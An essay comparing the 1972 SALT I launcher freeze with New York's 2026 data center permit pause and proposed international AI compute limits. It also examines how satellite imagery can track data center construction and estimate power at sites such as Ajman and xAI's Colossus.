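The American figures follow the counting rules in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran 1997), a study for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that tracked nuclear arsenals. The Soviet figures come from *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008), which draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on the defense industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee. The Soviet warhead totals are sums from Podvig's list of missiles by type. They count SS-11s that carried three warheads as having one, because the three could not be aimed separately.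 Counts based on American intelligence give a lower Soviet total for 1977, about 2,400 warheads, but nearly the same total for 1982.

The Soviet rows leave out the old SS-7 and SS-8 launchers, which the Soviets were giving up in exchange for submarine tubes. With those included, the number of launchers fell. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* estimated that 1,527 were operational on 1 October 1972, and by 1980 the Soviets had 1,398. The exchange explains most of the fall. The freeze let the Soviets add 210 submarine tubes above their base level, and if they had given up an ICBM launcher for each one, their 1972 total of 1,618 would have dropped to 1,408.

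### More warheads in the same silos

The United States deployed missiles with multiple warheads before the Soviet Union did. It put the first Minuteman III on alert in August 1970, almost two years before the freeze, and by July 1975 it had 550 of them, each with up to three warheads. It also had 450 Minuteman IIs and 54 Titan IIs with one warhead each. That makes up to 2,154 warheads, or 2,144 after subtracting ten Minuteman IIs that, instead of warheads, carried radio transmitters for sending launch orders.

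The Soviets deployed their first MIRVed missile in 1974. According to Podvig, the SS-17 carried four warheads and the SS-19 six. The SS-18 carried eight at first, and later versions carried ten. The SS-17 and SS-19 went into silos built for the SS-11, which led to the dispute about the SS-19's size. The SS-18 replaced the heavy SS-9.

The heavy silos show how much difference this made. At full deployment the Soviets had 308 SS-18s. With a single-warhead SS-9 in each, the same 308 silos would have held 308 warheads. In 1983, 278 of the SS-18s carried ten warheads and the other 30 carried one very large warhead:

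278 × 10 + 30 × 1 = 2,810 warheads

The Soviets increased the number of warheads in these silos about ninefold without digging new ones. But Article II kept them from putting SS-18s into the much more numerous SS-11 silos.

Satellites could count the silos but not the warheads. Paul Nitze, the Pentagon's representative on the American delegation, was sure that technicians could change the number of warheads on a missile in about six hours, according to his biography, *America's Cold Warrior*. He therefore doubted that even inspectors could reliably enforce a MIRV limit.

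The Soviets had begun developing the SS-18 in 1969 and the other two missiles in 1970, so the freeze did not push them into building these missiles. At the time, they were bitterly debating whether to keep a large force of vulnerable missiles or build one that could survive an attack. They settled on MIRVed missiles in hardened silos. Within a year of the signing, Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Nixon that since May 1972 the Soviets had flown two new liquid-fueled ICBMs for the first time. When Nixon asked whether the agreement was keeping the United States from anything it should be doing, Moorer said no, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*.

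### Was the freeze worth having?

Supporters said that the freeze stopped a Soviet program that was adding about 200 launchers a year, and that the United States had no such program to give up. In 1972, Kissinger's office advised officials to compare the agreement with what would happen without one, rather than with an ideal one. It estimated that the United States could not compete in numbers of missiles until 1978. Kissinger also thought Congress would not have funded a missile race. In *The Permanent Challenge of Peace* (1976), a speech defending his Soviet policy, he recalled that opponents had challenged every new weapons program of the period, and that missile defense had survived in the Senate by one vote.

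The figure of 200 a year is plausible as an average. American estimates put the Soviet ICBM total at 900 in 1968 and 1,618 in 1972, an increase of about 180 a year. But silo construction seems to have been slowing before the freeze. The CIA's estimate for October 1972 was only about 90 short of 1,618, so at the old pace the Soviets would have needed at most about half a year to finish the rest. In Podvig's figures, the number of newer launchers in service rose by only 54 between 1970 and 1971, and then fell slightly.

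The supporters had a stronger case on submarines. The Soviets were building eight or nine missile submarines a year. Kissinger's office expected that without an agreement, the Soviets could have 80 to 85 modern submarines in five years, carrying more than 1,000 missiles. The freeze limited them to 62 submarines and 950 missiles.

The Soviets might not have dug many more silos without the freeze. Podvig doubts that arms control limited their ICBM program. According to him, the cost of converting silos was apparently the main limit on the new missiles, and the Soviets had planned for 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s. They ended up with close to that number. In 1981 and 1982, American intelligence assumed that the Soviets would ignore SALT II and predicted that they would have about 10,000 ICBM warheads by 1988.

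SALT II allowed each side 820 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs. According to Norris and Cochran, the Soviets had 150 SS-17s, 308 SS-18s and 360 SS-19s at full deployment, or 818 in total. This was probably not a coincidence, but the totals alone don't show whether the Soviets stopped because of the limit or accepted 820 because they already planned to stop there.

In an early critique that the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) republished, critics objected that the administration compared the agreement with a forecast of Soviet forces five years later and ignored how small those forces had been when the talks began. This is a fair warning, because a government can make almost any agreement look good by predicting something worse. But the Soviets had already built most of their new silos by 1972. A freeze could not undo that, and according to Kissinger's office the Soviets had rejected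 reductions to equal levels.

Nitze had wanted reductions from the start. His plan allowed each side 500 ICBMs, each no larger than 50 cubic meters, which would have ruled out even the "light" SS-11. He feared that an interim agreement would only slow the arms race but persuade Americans that it was over, and that Congress would then stop funding the weapons the United States could bargain with. He was partly right about the funding. In 1972 Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird told senators that three programs had to continue under the agreement: the Trident submarine, the B-1 bomber and a defense for missile silos. The Heritage Foundation pointed out in 1979 that only Trident was still viable by the time the agreement expired.

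Senator Henry Jackson objected to the unequal numbers. When Congress approved the agreement in September 1972, it adopted his amendment asking that no future agreement limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The administration answered that the Americans had more warheads, more accurate missiles and more bombers. Jackson and Nitze expected the advantage in warheads to be temporary. They were right about ICBMs, but the American lead across all strategic forces lasted longer. In January 1981 the Defense Department still counted 9,000 American warheads against 7,000 Soviet ones.

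James Schlesinger, secretary of defense from 1973 to 1975, worried most about throw-weight. In August 1974 Kissinger asked him whether the United States could let the Soviets have more launchers in return for an American lead in MIRVed ones. Schlesinger answered that MIRVs were "a lot of crap" without accuracy and throw-weight, according to *SALT II*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Defense's official history. He thought the larger Soviet missiles would eventually be able to destroy the Minuteman force in its silos.

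Both sides had chosen MIRVs before the freeze, and the agreement let the arms race continue in that direction. The same history goes too far in concluding that SALT made the race worse by leaving MIRVs unlimited and allowing modernization. Not all of the critics were eager to stop the competition in MIRVs, either. Nitze had at first favored a MIRV ban, but by March 1970 he was telling Nixon that the United States needed MIRVs.

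The danger to Minuteman also turned out to be smaller than the critics thought. In 1978 American intelligence projected that by 1988 only about 17 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles would survive an attack with two warheads aimed at each silo. That projection depended heavily on the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The Americans believed that half the warheads on the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s would land within 220 to 280 meters of the target. In Soviet flight tests of one of these missiles, the distance was about 400 meters, and the others performed similarly. Podvig calculates that in 1991 the Soviets had barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited them with a decade earlier.

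In 1972 Gerard Smith correctly told senators that within five years the Soviets would not have anything like a 95 percent chance of destroying American ICBMs. Laird was less accurate when he said the agreement had "applied brakes to the momentum of Soviet strategic missile deployments," because it had slowed the deployment of launchers but not of the missiles inside them.

Podvig's archival figures also provide a check on the satellite intelligence. He found that American intelligence had known the number of Soviet missiles well, but had found their capabilities much harder to judge. Its large mistakes were about the missiles' accuracy and the strength of their silos, neither of which the agreement covered.

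### Expiry, accusations and abandonment

The Interim Agreement expired on 3 October 1977, but the two governments continued to observe it under parallel statements they had issued in September. Two months after it expired, Laird, by then out of office, charged in *Reader's Digest* that the Russians were cheating. He alleged much more than the Soviet delay in dismantling launchers in 1976, the only breach that American officials acknowledged. The Carter administration responded with the State Department's account of February 1978. The government had better evidence than Laird, at least on the number of silos.

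Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. Nineteen senators sent Carter a letter expressing serious concerns about it, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its SALT II documents. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Senate never voted on the treaty. Both countries still kept roughly to its limits for several years, which sometimes meant giving up working weapons. In June 1985 the White House announced it would dismantle a missile submarine to stay below the treaty's ceiling on MIRVed missiles. The Navy took the submarine, the USS *Sam Rayburn*, out of service that September and turned it into a training ship.

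President Ronald Reagan had by then made much broader accusations than Laird's. From January 1984 his administration sent Congress a series of reports on Soviet violations of arms control agreements. Three of the main charges concerned missiles and missile defense:

- The Soviets were building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. They said it was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 their foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it violated the treaty.
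- They were encrypting telemetry from missile tests, which SALT II forbade when it impeded verification. They replied that the treaty allowed encryption of data that was not needed for checking compliance.
- They had developed the mobile SS-25, although SALT II allowed only one new type of ICBM and they had already named another. They said the SS-25 was a modernized SS-13.

In December 1985 the administration also charged that the Soviets were violating the Interim Agreement itself by using facilities left at dismantled SS-7 sites to support the SS-25. None of the main charges was that the Soviets had secretly dug new silos.

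The archival figures suggest that the Soviets took the numerical limit seriously. In Podvig's table, the first 99 SS-25s appear in 1985, the same year the last 100 of the original SS-11s disappear, so the total fell from 1,398 to 1,397. Replacing silos with mobile launchers made the force harder to monitor and did not address the complaint about new types, but it did not make the force larger.

On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would dismantle two more submarines but would base future decisions about its forces on the threat from Soviet forces rather than on the SALT limits. He cited Soviet violations, but critics, including many in Congress, replied that the limits still restrained the Soviets, who had more missiles in production and could expand faster. SALT II would in any case have expired at the end of 1985. The United States exceeded one of the treaty's ceilings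 in November 1986, when it put another bomber armed with cruise missiles into service.

Neither country then rushed to build new silos. The Soviet total was still 1,398 in 1990. The United States retired its last Titan II in May 1987 and put its new MX missile, which carried up to ten warheads, into existing Minuteman silos. By the late 1980s, at least, something other than the SALT limits was keeping the number of silos down. Later treaties limited warheads as well as launchers, but New START, the last treaty cap on these forces, expired in February 2026.

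## New York's data center moratorium and proposals for an international freeze

On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first American state to pause permits for large data centers. Like Article I of the Interim Agreement, her order restricts new construction and lets existing facilities run. It has a different purpose, which is to protect electricity customers, water supplies and the power grid, and it covers ordinary cloud computing as well as AI.

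A data center is a building or campus full of computer servers, with the power supply and cooling they need. In an AI data center, many of the servers hold AI chips, processors specialized for training and running AI models. A data center's size is usually measured by the electrical power it can draw, in megawatts (MW).

### The New York order

New York's order applies to data centers that use, or could use, 50 MW or more, according to ISOC LIVE's summary, *New York State E.O. 62*. A half-empty building with a 60 MW supply is therefore covered, much as an empty silo still counted under SALT I. The law firm Cuddy & Feder estimates that a data center of this size typically has at least 150,000 square feet.

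New York's order counts facilities on the same or adjoining sites as one data center (Phillips Lytle, *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). It exempts facilities used primarily for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. Its definition of a data center does not mention AI.

The order tells the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to stop processing only applications for discretionary permits to build or expand a data center. The department can refuse these permits on the merits, and they include some permits for wetlands, air pollution or water use. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) notes that developers can still get routine approvals that involve no such judgment. Local governments can also keep issuing zoning approvals and building permits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center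 Permitting Pause* (2026), the pause may not apply to a project that needs only local permits, even one larger than 50 MW.

The department enforces the pause by withholding permits. It may also require applicants to state in writing whether a project involves a data center, so a developer cannot avoid the order by not mentioning the data center in an application. The department does not have to search for construction sites, because developers who need its permits must apply to it.

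The department can continue with an application that it had judged complete before 14 July 2026, even if the developer has not broken ground. Projects with incomplete applications have to wait. Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, say the order does not address permit renewals for projects under construction, and they advise builders to ask the department how it will treat them. Whether developers who have already spent heavily have a legal right to finish is also unsettled. The 1972 freeze depended on whether a launcher was under active construction rather than on paperwork, and satellites could at least partly check this.

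The order covers expansions in the same way as new buildings and has no separate rule for relocation. A company that closed a data center in Buffalo and wanted to replace it near Albany would need the same permits as any other builder and would get no credit for the closure. If the company instead put newer chips into its existing building, the order would probably not affect it unless the work required a new environmental permit.

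The pause lasts until another agency, the Department of Public Service, completes a study of the environmental effects of data centers. The governor's press release announced a pause of up to one year. Kosek and Lee report a 12-month deadline for the study, but Phillips Lytle and Davis Wright Tremaine found no deadline in the order itself.

The state's reasons are almost entirely about infrastructure. By May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12,000 MW of data centers to New York's grid, with more than 8,000 MW of that requested in 2025. Officials feared that utilities would build expensive equipment for data centers that never opened, and that households would pay for it. They also worried about water, air quality and noise. Randolph (2026), in *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*, describes the pause as time for the state to work out how to measure these effects.

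The legislature had wanted something stricter. On 4 June it passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would impose a one-year pause on state permits for data centers with a peak demand of 20 MW or more. Hochul issued her order instead of signing it. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* that a bill with stringent rules for data centers, apparently the same one, was on its way to her in early December.

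### Limits elsewhere

Other governments have restricted data centers for similar reasons. At least 15 American states had considered a pause by July 2026 and at least 100 localities had adopted one, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it because it did not exempt a project in the town of Jay. Texas's governor paused approvals for new data centers to connect to the grid.

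Allwork.Space's *Governments Around The World Are Putting the Brakes On New Data Centers* (2026), which reprints a Reuters list, includes several European cases. Amsterdam stopped new data centers for a year in 2019, and in 2025 it barred new ones and expansions until at least 2030. Ireland's grid operator effectively blocked new connections around Dublin from 2021 to December 2025. Denmark's grid operator paused large new connections when data centers totaling about 14,000 MW, twice the country's peak electricity demand, were waiting to connect, according to Tech Brew's *The data center alarm heard 'round the world*.

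All these governments acted on their own territory, where they can refuse a permit or a grid connection, and none had to find out what a rival was building.

### A draft agreement on AI training

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers argue that superhuman AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development and drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

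The 2025 draft limits the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer may use to train a model:

- Up to 10²² FLOP, developers need no approval.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, they must report the training run in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

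Models that already existed when the agreement took effect could receive no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than the general limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

To make these limits enforceable, every country would have to declare any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would have 120 days to put all such clusters in declared sites, where inspectors and instruments would monitor how the owners used the chips. Anyone who wanted to move AI chips would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval.

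Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 chips based on how long that many would take to train a model. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in a low-precision format, so 16 of them working at half that speed would do 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years, so a secret cluster just under the limit would be of little use for banned training.

This agreement would regulate the use of data centers without freezing their construction. Large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into larger facilities, and Scher and colleagues expect that some countries would need to build more space for them. A freeze on construction would make this consolidation harder. Chip production could continue under monitoring, although the agreement's governing council could cap annual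 output to stop countries from stockpiling.

The draft borrows from SALT I, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for protecting each side's satellites from interference. Its withdrawal clause also follows the 1972 wording, but requires 12 months' notice instead of six. During that time, a withdrawing country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, whereas the Soviet Union could have left the Interim Agreement with all its silos intact.

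The United States and China would start as the only members of the governing council, and each would have a veto. Scher and colleagues presented a shorter version of the proposal at a conference in 2026, with the same training limits and 16-chip threshold. They acknowledge that neither government has the political will for such an agreement, but they mention a 2024 understanding between the two countries to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons. That understanding limits one use of AI but not the amount of computing.

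In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for a different kind of limit, one on how far a model's abilities may exceed those of humans, The Next Web reported.

### A clause on the pattern of Article I

A construction freeze would need its own text. Adapted from Article I and the statements attached to it, a clause might read:

> 1. The Parties undertake not to start construction of additional large AI data centers after the date of signature.
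> 2. A large AI data center is a facility, or a group of facilities on the same or adjoining sites, that houses AI chips and can draw 50 megawatts or more.
> 3. A Party may complete a data center that was under active construction on the date of signature, up to the capacity it declared on that date.
> 4. Enlarging a data center beyond its declared capacity, or converting another building into a large AI data center, counts as starting construction.
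> 5. Closing a data center does not entitle a Party to build a replacement elsewhere.

Developers can avoid the size threshold fairly easily. Davis Polk advised clients with early-stage projects in New York to consider whether they could restructure them to stay below 50 MW. In the Netherlands, where the national government restricts very large data centers to two locations, Microsoft won approval in January 2026 for a project split into three towers, each below the size limit.

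The rule about adjoining sites would stop a company from dividing one campus into three, but not from building on three sites a few miles apart and connecting them by cable. An earlier New York bill also covered facilities that affiliated companies owned or operated, according to JD Supra's *New York Proposes Moratorium On Data Center Permits*. A state can find out who owns a building within its borders, but another country could not learn this from satellite images. Scher and colleagues would treat chips in different places as one cluster if fast connections link them, and satellite images would not show those connections either.

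A lower threshold would make splitting less attractive. A company that wanted 500 MW would need at least 11 sites if each had to stay under 50 MW, and at least 26 if the limit were 20 MW. But it would also cover more facilities that have little to do with advanced AI, and the other side would have more buildings to check.

Even 20 MW is far above Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100s. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 16 of them draw about 22 kilowatts. New York's threshold is more than 2,000 times that. A construction freeze could probably never cover clusters that small, because they fit in an ordinary room.

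"Start of construction" caused little trouble in 1972 because a missile silo is recognizable from quite early on. New York avoids having to identify when data center construction starts by looking at permit applications. The parties to an international freeze would have to choose an event that foreign observers could see. Land clearing comes first, but it could be for a warehouse. Electrical and cooling equipment is better evidence, but the building may be nearly finished by the time it arrives. Foundations seem a reasonable compromise, as long as each side can ask the other what a large new building is for. The Standing Consultative Commission handled questions of this kind, though slowly.

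Paragraph 3 is stricter than its 1972 equivalent because a data center can grow much more during construction than a silo can. In July 2026, Meta announced that a data center it was already building in Louisiana would have a capacity of 5,000 MW instead of the planned 2,000, according to Tech Brew. A simple exemption for sites under construction would allow the extra 3,000 MW, which equals the capacity of sixty data centers at New York's threshold. The clause therefore depends on a list of declared capacities for all unfinished sites, which SALT I did not have.

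The exemption would also encourage companies to break ground before the freeze began. The parties could discourage this by choosing a cutoff date before the signing, as the Americans proposed in 1972, but they would then have to decide what to do with projects begun between the two dates. A deadline for finishing exempted sites would help prevent companies from keeping a site "under construction" for years and using it as a reserve.

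Paragraph 5 explicitly bans relocation, which SALT I banned only by implication, and it prevents the same temporary surplus. But the ban would be a greater burden for data centers than it was for silos. If a region ran short of water or electricity, a government could not move its data centers elsewhere. It could shut them, but it would lose the capacity permanently. The parties could make an exception for buildings destroyed by fire or flood, but they would need to agree on how to confirm the loss.

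The hardest term to define is "AI". New York's moratorium avoids defining it by covering all large data centers outside the exempted categories. Those exemptions would be dangerous in an arms control agreement, because a laboratory training the most advanced models could plausibly claim to be an exempt research facility.

A bill in Congress by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would pause data centers above 20 MW that have high-performance server racks or liquid cooling, along with facilities used to develop or operate AI models at scale. Physical features such as racks and cooling are easier to define than a facility's purpose. But server racks are indoors, and companies could use liquid cooling for other kinds of computing.

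Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and they rely on a cluster's total computing power, which an inspector could measure. A party that can monitor only by satellite would do better to delete the words "that houses AI chips" from paragraph 2 and freeze all large data centers. That would make the rule much easier to check, but it would also stop construction of data centers for banking, video streaming and ordinary cloud services.

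### The case for and against a freeze

The most obvious drawback is the loss of benefits. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would mean forgoing useful AI capabilities, hurting industry and financial markets, and giving up the American technological lead. They think this is worthwhile because they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable. People who think the risk is much lower will probably not be persuaded.

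Their agreement keeps one large benefit, since people could still use existing AI models and companies could add chips to run them. A construction freeze would limit the capacity for running models as well as for training new ones. If demand for AI services kept growing, companies would have to ration their capacity or raise prices. The objection about lost benefits is therefore stronger against a construction freeze than against limits on training, at least in the short term.

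Brookings, a research institute in Washington, raises a different objection, that moratoriums do not replace oversight because they do little about data centers that companies are already building or operating and do not reduce the demand for computing. It calls for public reporting, agreements with local communities and protection for electricity customers. It also warns that long or broad bans could damage the digital economy.

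Supporters of a pause can reply that it gives officials time to write such rules before the number of data centers grows further. New York's order takes this approach, tying the pause to a study while the state works on new rules for grid connections. The Interim Agreement was also meant to allow time to negotiate a replacement, but it expired before the replacement was ready.

Brookings' point about existing facilities matters more for AI safety than for electricity bills. On the earlier assumptions, a 50 MW data center could hold about 35,000 H100s. If all of them trained one model, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level Scher and colleagues would ban, in about eight hours. A freeze on new buildings would not stop existing data centers of this size from doing this.

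Training methods also improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Over five years, the length of the Interim Agreement, that would be a factor of 243. A freeze would probably slow this progress somewhat, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, but would not stop it. The institute's draft therefore also bans some AI research, a measure its writers say they dislike.

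Many members of Congress also worry that an American pause would let China take the lead. Scher and colleagues partly agree, estimating that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. An agreement that bound both countries would avoid this, but it would raise a question of fairness, because a freeze at current levels favors whoever has built more. The Soviets turned down the freeze Johnson proposed when they were behind, and accepted one only after they had passed the United States in ICBM launchers.

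The best argument for freezing construction is that it might require much less intrusion than the measures Scher and colleagues propose. They want inspectors inside data centers, access to training data and monitoring of researchers, and they concede that a government could misuse some of these powers. Their proposal could also expose commercial and military secrets. A rule about large buildings would need few of these measures if satellites and public records were enough to check it. The danger, which Harris saw in arms control, is that negotiators would choose a limit because they could verify it.

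A freeze might still be useful as an early step. Scher and colleagues warn that chips will become harder to track as they spread, and stopping new construction would at least limit the number of large sites that inspectors might later have to monitor. Their staged plan does not include a construction freeze. It begins with declarations and research on verification, followed by confidential exchanges about the location and capacity of data centers. Those exchanges would supply the list of existing and unfinished sites required for paragraph 3, so a freeze would be easier to introduce after them.

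## Watching data centers go up: Ajman and Colossus

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), a trained imagery analyst followed two large data centers in commercial satellite images. One is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where construction began in 2024. The other is Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, and which was already operating.

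The analyst used ordinary daylight photographs, some free and some for sale. Most of the equipment around a data center is recognizable at a resolution of 50 centimeters, about what the American GAMBIT spy satellites achieved in the late 1960s. A recent image of that quality costs from a few hundred to several thousand dollars. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites supply free images at a resolution of ten meters, enough to show cleared land and large buildings.

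### Ajman against its press releases

On 15 October 2024, Khazna Data Centers, a large builder in the Middle East, announced that it had broken ground at Ajman. It planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each, or 100 MW in total, on 100,000 square meters.

Satellites had photographed the first activity five months earlier, on 3 May 2024. The image shows two fenced yards near an existing power station, with vehicles, materials and white storage units. Someone who did not know Khazna's plans would have had little reason to suspect that a data center was being built there.

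The October announcement was accurate. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark line where crews had disturbed the ground. A sharper image from 16 November shows that the line was the beginning of a paved road.

Khazna next said, on 21 April 2025, that the "steel structures" were complete, which was wrong, or at least very generous. On 3 April the foundations had still been unfinished, with bare ground at the eastern end. Eighteen days was little time to finish them and put up the steel, and later images show that this didn't happen. In late May and June crews were still covering the dark foundation layer with a paler material, probably concrete. The steel was nearing completion only around 22 August, and even then part of the eastern foundation had nothing on it. The study allows that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but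 on the usual meaning the claim was at least four months early.

The company had also promised that the data center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but the roof was still being installed on 13 November, after that quarter had ended. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. In April 2025 Khazna gave December 2026 as the completion date for an "initial project phase". That date is much more believable, since it is 26 months after the groundbreaking.

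Like Khazna, Fermi has claimed more progress than it has made. The company, which plans a 17,000 MW campus in Amarillo, Texas, says on its website that the initial phase of construction is complete, but Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* reports that satellite images showed that work had not begun on any buildings.

These companies presumably wanted to impress customers and investors. Under a freeze that exempted unfinished sites, developers would have another reason to exaggerate. Images like those of Ajman could expose a false claim, though they can't always date the work to the week. The published ones suggest that foundation work began between 16 November 2024 and 3 April 2025, a gap of four and a half months. Free Sentinel-2 images are taken often enough that they could probably narrow that gap.

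### Stages of construction

The study divides construction into eight stages. The table sets them against the images of Ajman.

| Stage | At Ajman |
|---|---|
| Site clearing | Fenced yards on 3 May 2024, disturbed ground by 14 October |
| Laying out the data halls | Site outline visible on 14 October 2024 |
| Foundations | Unfinished on 3 April 2025 |
| Steel frame | Nearly complete around 22 August 2025 |
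| Roof | Well advanced on 13 November 2025 |
| Cladding | After the last image |
| Ventilation, substations and cooling equipment | After the last image |
| Commissioning | After the last image |

The equipment that best distinguishes a data center is installed late in construction. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how that research organization tracks AI data centers, names three features that together separate them from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and a substation. An observer may therefore watch a large building for a year before being sure what it is. Loading bays and trucks around the edges suggest a warehouse. Before the roof goes on, the open foundations can also help, since they may show where the rows of server racks will stand.

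Commissioning happens mostly indoors, so satellite images only sometimes show whether a data center is running. In March 2026, four buildings at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had their roofs on, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) could not confirm that they were operating. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats colored streaks on the cooling fans at a Meta site as strong evidence that two buildings were running. Moving fan blades leave these streaks in satellite images. Cars were also parked at the entrances.

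### What is visible at Colossus

According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), xAI built Colossus by converting a former Electrolux factory. The first sign of work was a new road on 24 April 2024, and by 2 September the site had 139 MW of computing power. The factory already had foundations, a frame and a roof, so an observer waiting for new foundations would have missed the whole project. The draft clause in the previous section forbids such conversions, but to enforce it the other side would have to watch existing industrial buildings as well as empty land.

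The equipment outside was easier to recognize. In an image from 19 October 2025, the Federation of American Scientists study identified:

- **Substations.** Three rectangular gray lots held transformers and thin steel frames that cast sharp shadows.
- **Gas turbines.** These stood in neat rows, all facing the same way, with exhaust stacks that look like circles from above and square air filters beside them.
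- **Backup generators.** They look like pale shipping containers in rows and have no fans.
- **Cooling equipment.** Cooling towers are large blocks with a row of big fans on top. Air-cooled chillers are smaller and have many small fans, which usually take an image sharper than 30 centimeters to make out.

The substations gave a first estimate of the site's power. In July 2024 the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, had published a satellite image that labeled one substation as 8 MW and a planned second one as 150 MW. The third was about the same size as the second, so the analyst inferred that it would also supply about 150 MW. The utility's own figures for the three were 8, 142 and 150 MW, or 300 MW in total. The inference was good, but it depended on the utility's label for a similar substation on the same site, which a foreign observer might not have.

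### Power from fans

Epoch AI estimates a data center's power from its coolers. Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so a site cannot run many more chips than its coolers can handle. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of a unit predict its capacity fairly well. It then calculates:

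IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computing equipment uses. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

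One check on the model is a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and from these the model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. According to a permit, the towers handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. At the industry's standard rate of 3 gallons a minute per cooling ton, and 4,396 watts per ton, that is a capacity of 211.7 MW.

Most estimates are less exact. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be half or double the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. But Epoch had tuned the model partly on those same figures, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In a broader analysis, Epoch estimated that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor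 of 1.4 of the true value.

For Colossus, the Federation of American Scientists reported Epoch's estimates as roughly 200 to 500 MW and noted that this was in line with the published 300 MW. But the top of that range is two and a half times the bottom, so many quite different data centers would also have fit. By June 2026, Epoch had a narrower estimate of 340 MW of IT power, which also drew on Musk's statements about the number of chips. This was close to the figure from Anthropic, which had by then agreed to rent the whole site and described it as more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips.

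Epoch AI's record of the site also shows that the method can mislead for a while. In September 2025 xAI was removing air-cooled chillers and installing cooling towers. Epoch lowered its estimate from 340 to 268 MW, then restored it in November, though the chips may well have been in the building throughout.

The worst errors come from confusing one type of cooler with another. Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

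This kind of error matters less for a ban on new construction than for a limit on capacity. A new campus of several hundred megawatts is obvious without a precise estimate. But if the estimate for a new building is 50 MW, New York's threshold, an error of a factor of 1.4 means the true figure could be anywhere from 36 to 70 MW, and the two sides could argue indefinitely over whether the freeze covered it. The same uncertainty would make it hard to hold an unfinished site to its declared capacity.

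### The turbines in Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists presents the gas turbines at Colossus as a success for overhead imagery. It says that xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, that photographs taken from an airplane showed 35 by April 2025, and that this was a clear violation. xAI removed the extra turbines after public complaints, and only 12 were visible by October.

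The counts are sound, but local records contradict the account of the permits. In August 2024 Patrick Anderson, Amanda Garcia and Sami Harrell, lawyers at the Southern Environmental Law Center, wrote to the county health department on behalf of environmental groups. Their letter, *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (2024), reported at least 18 turbines, visible on commercial satellite images. The county had told the lawyers that it had no permit applications for the address. Satellite images had therefore shown unpermitted turbines months before the flight.

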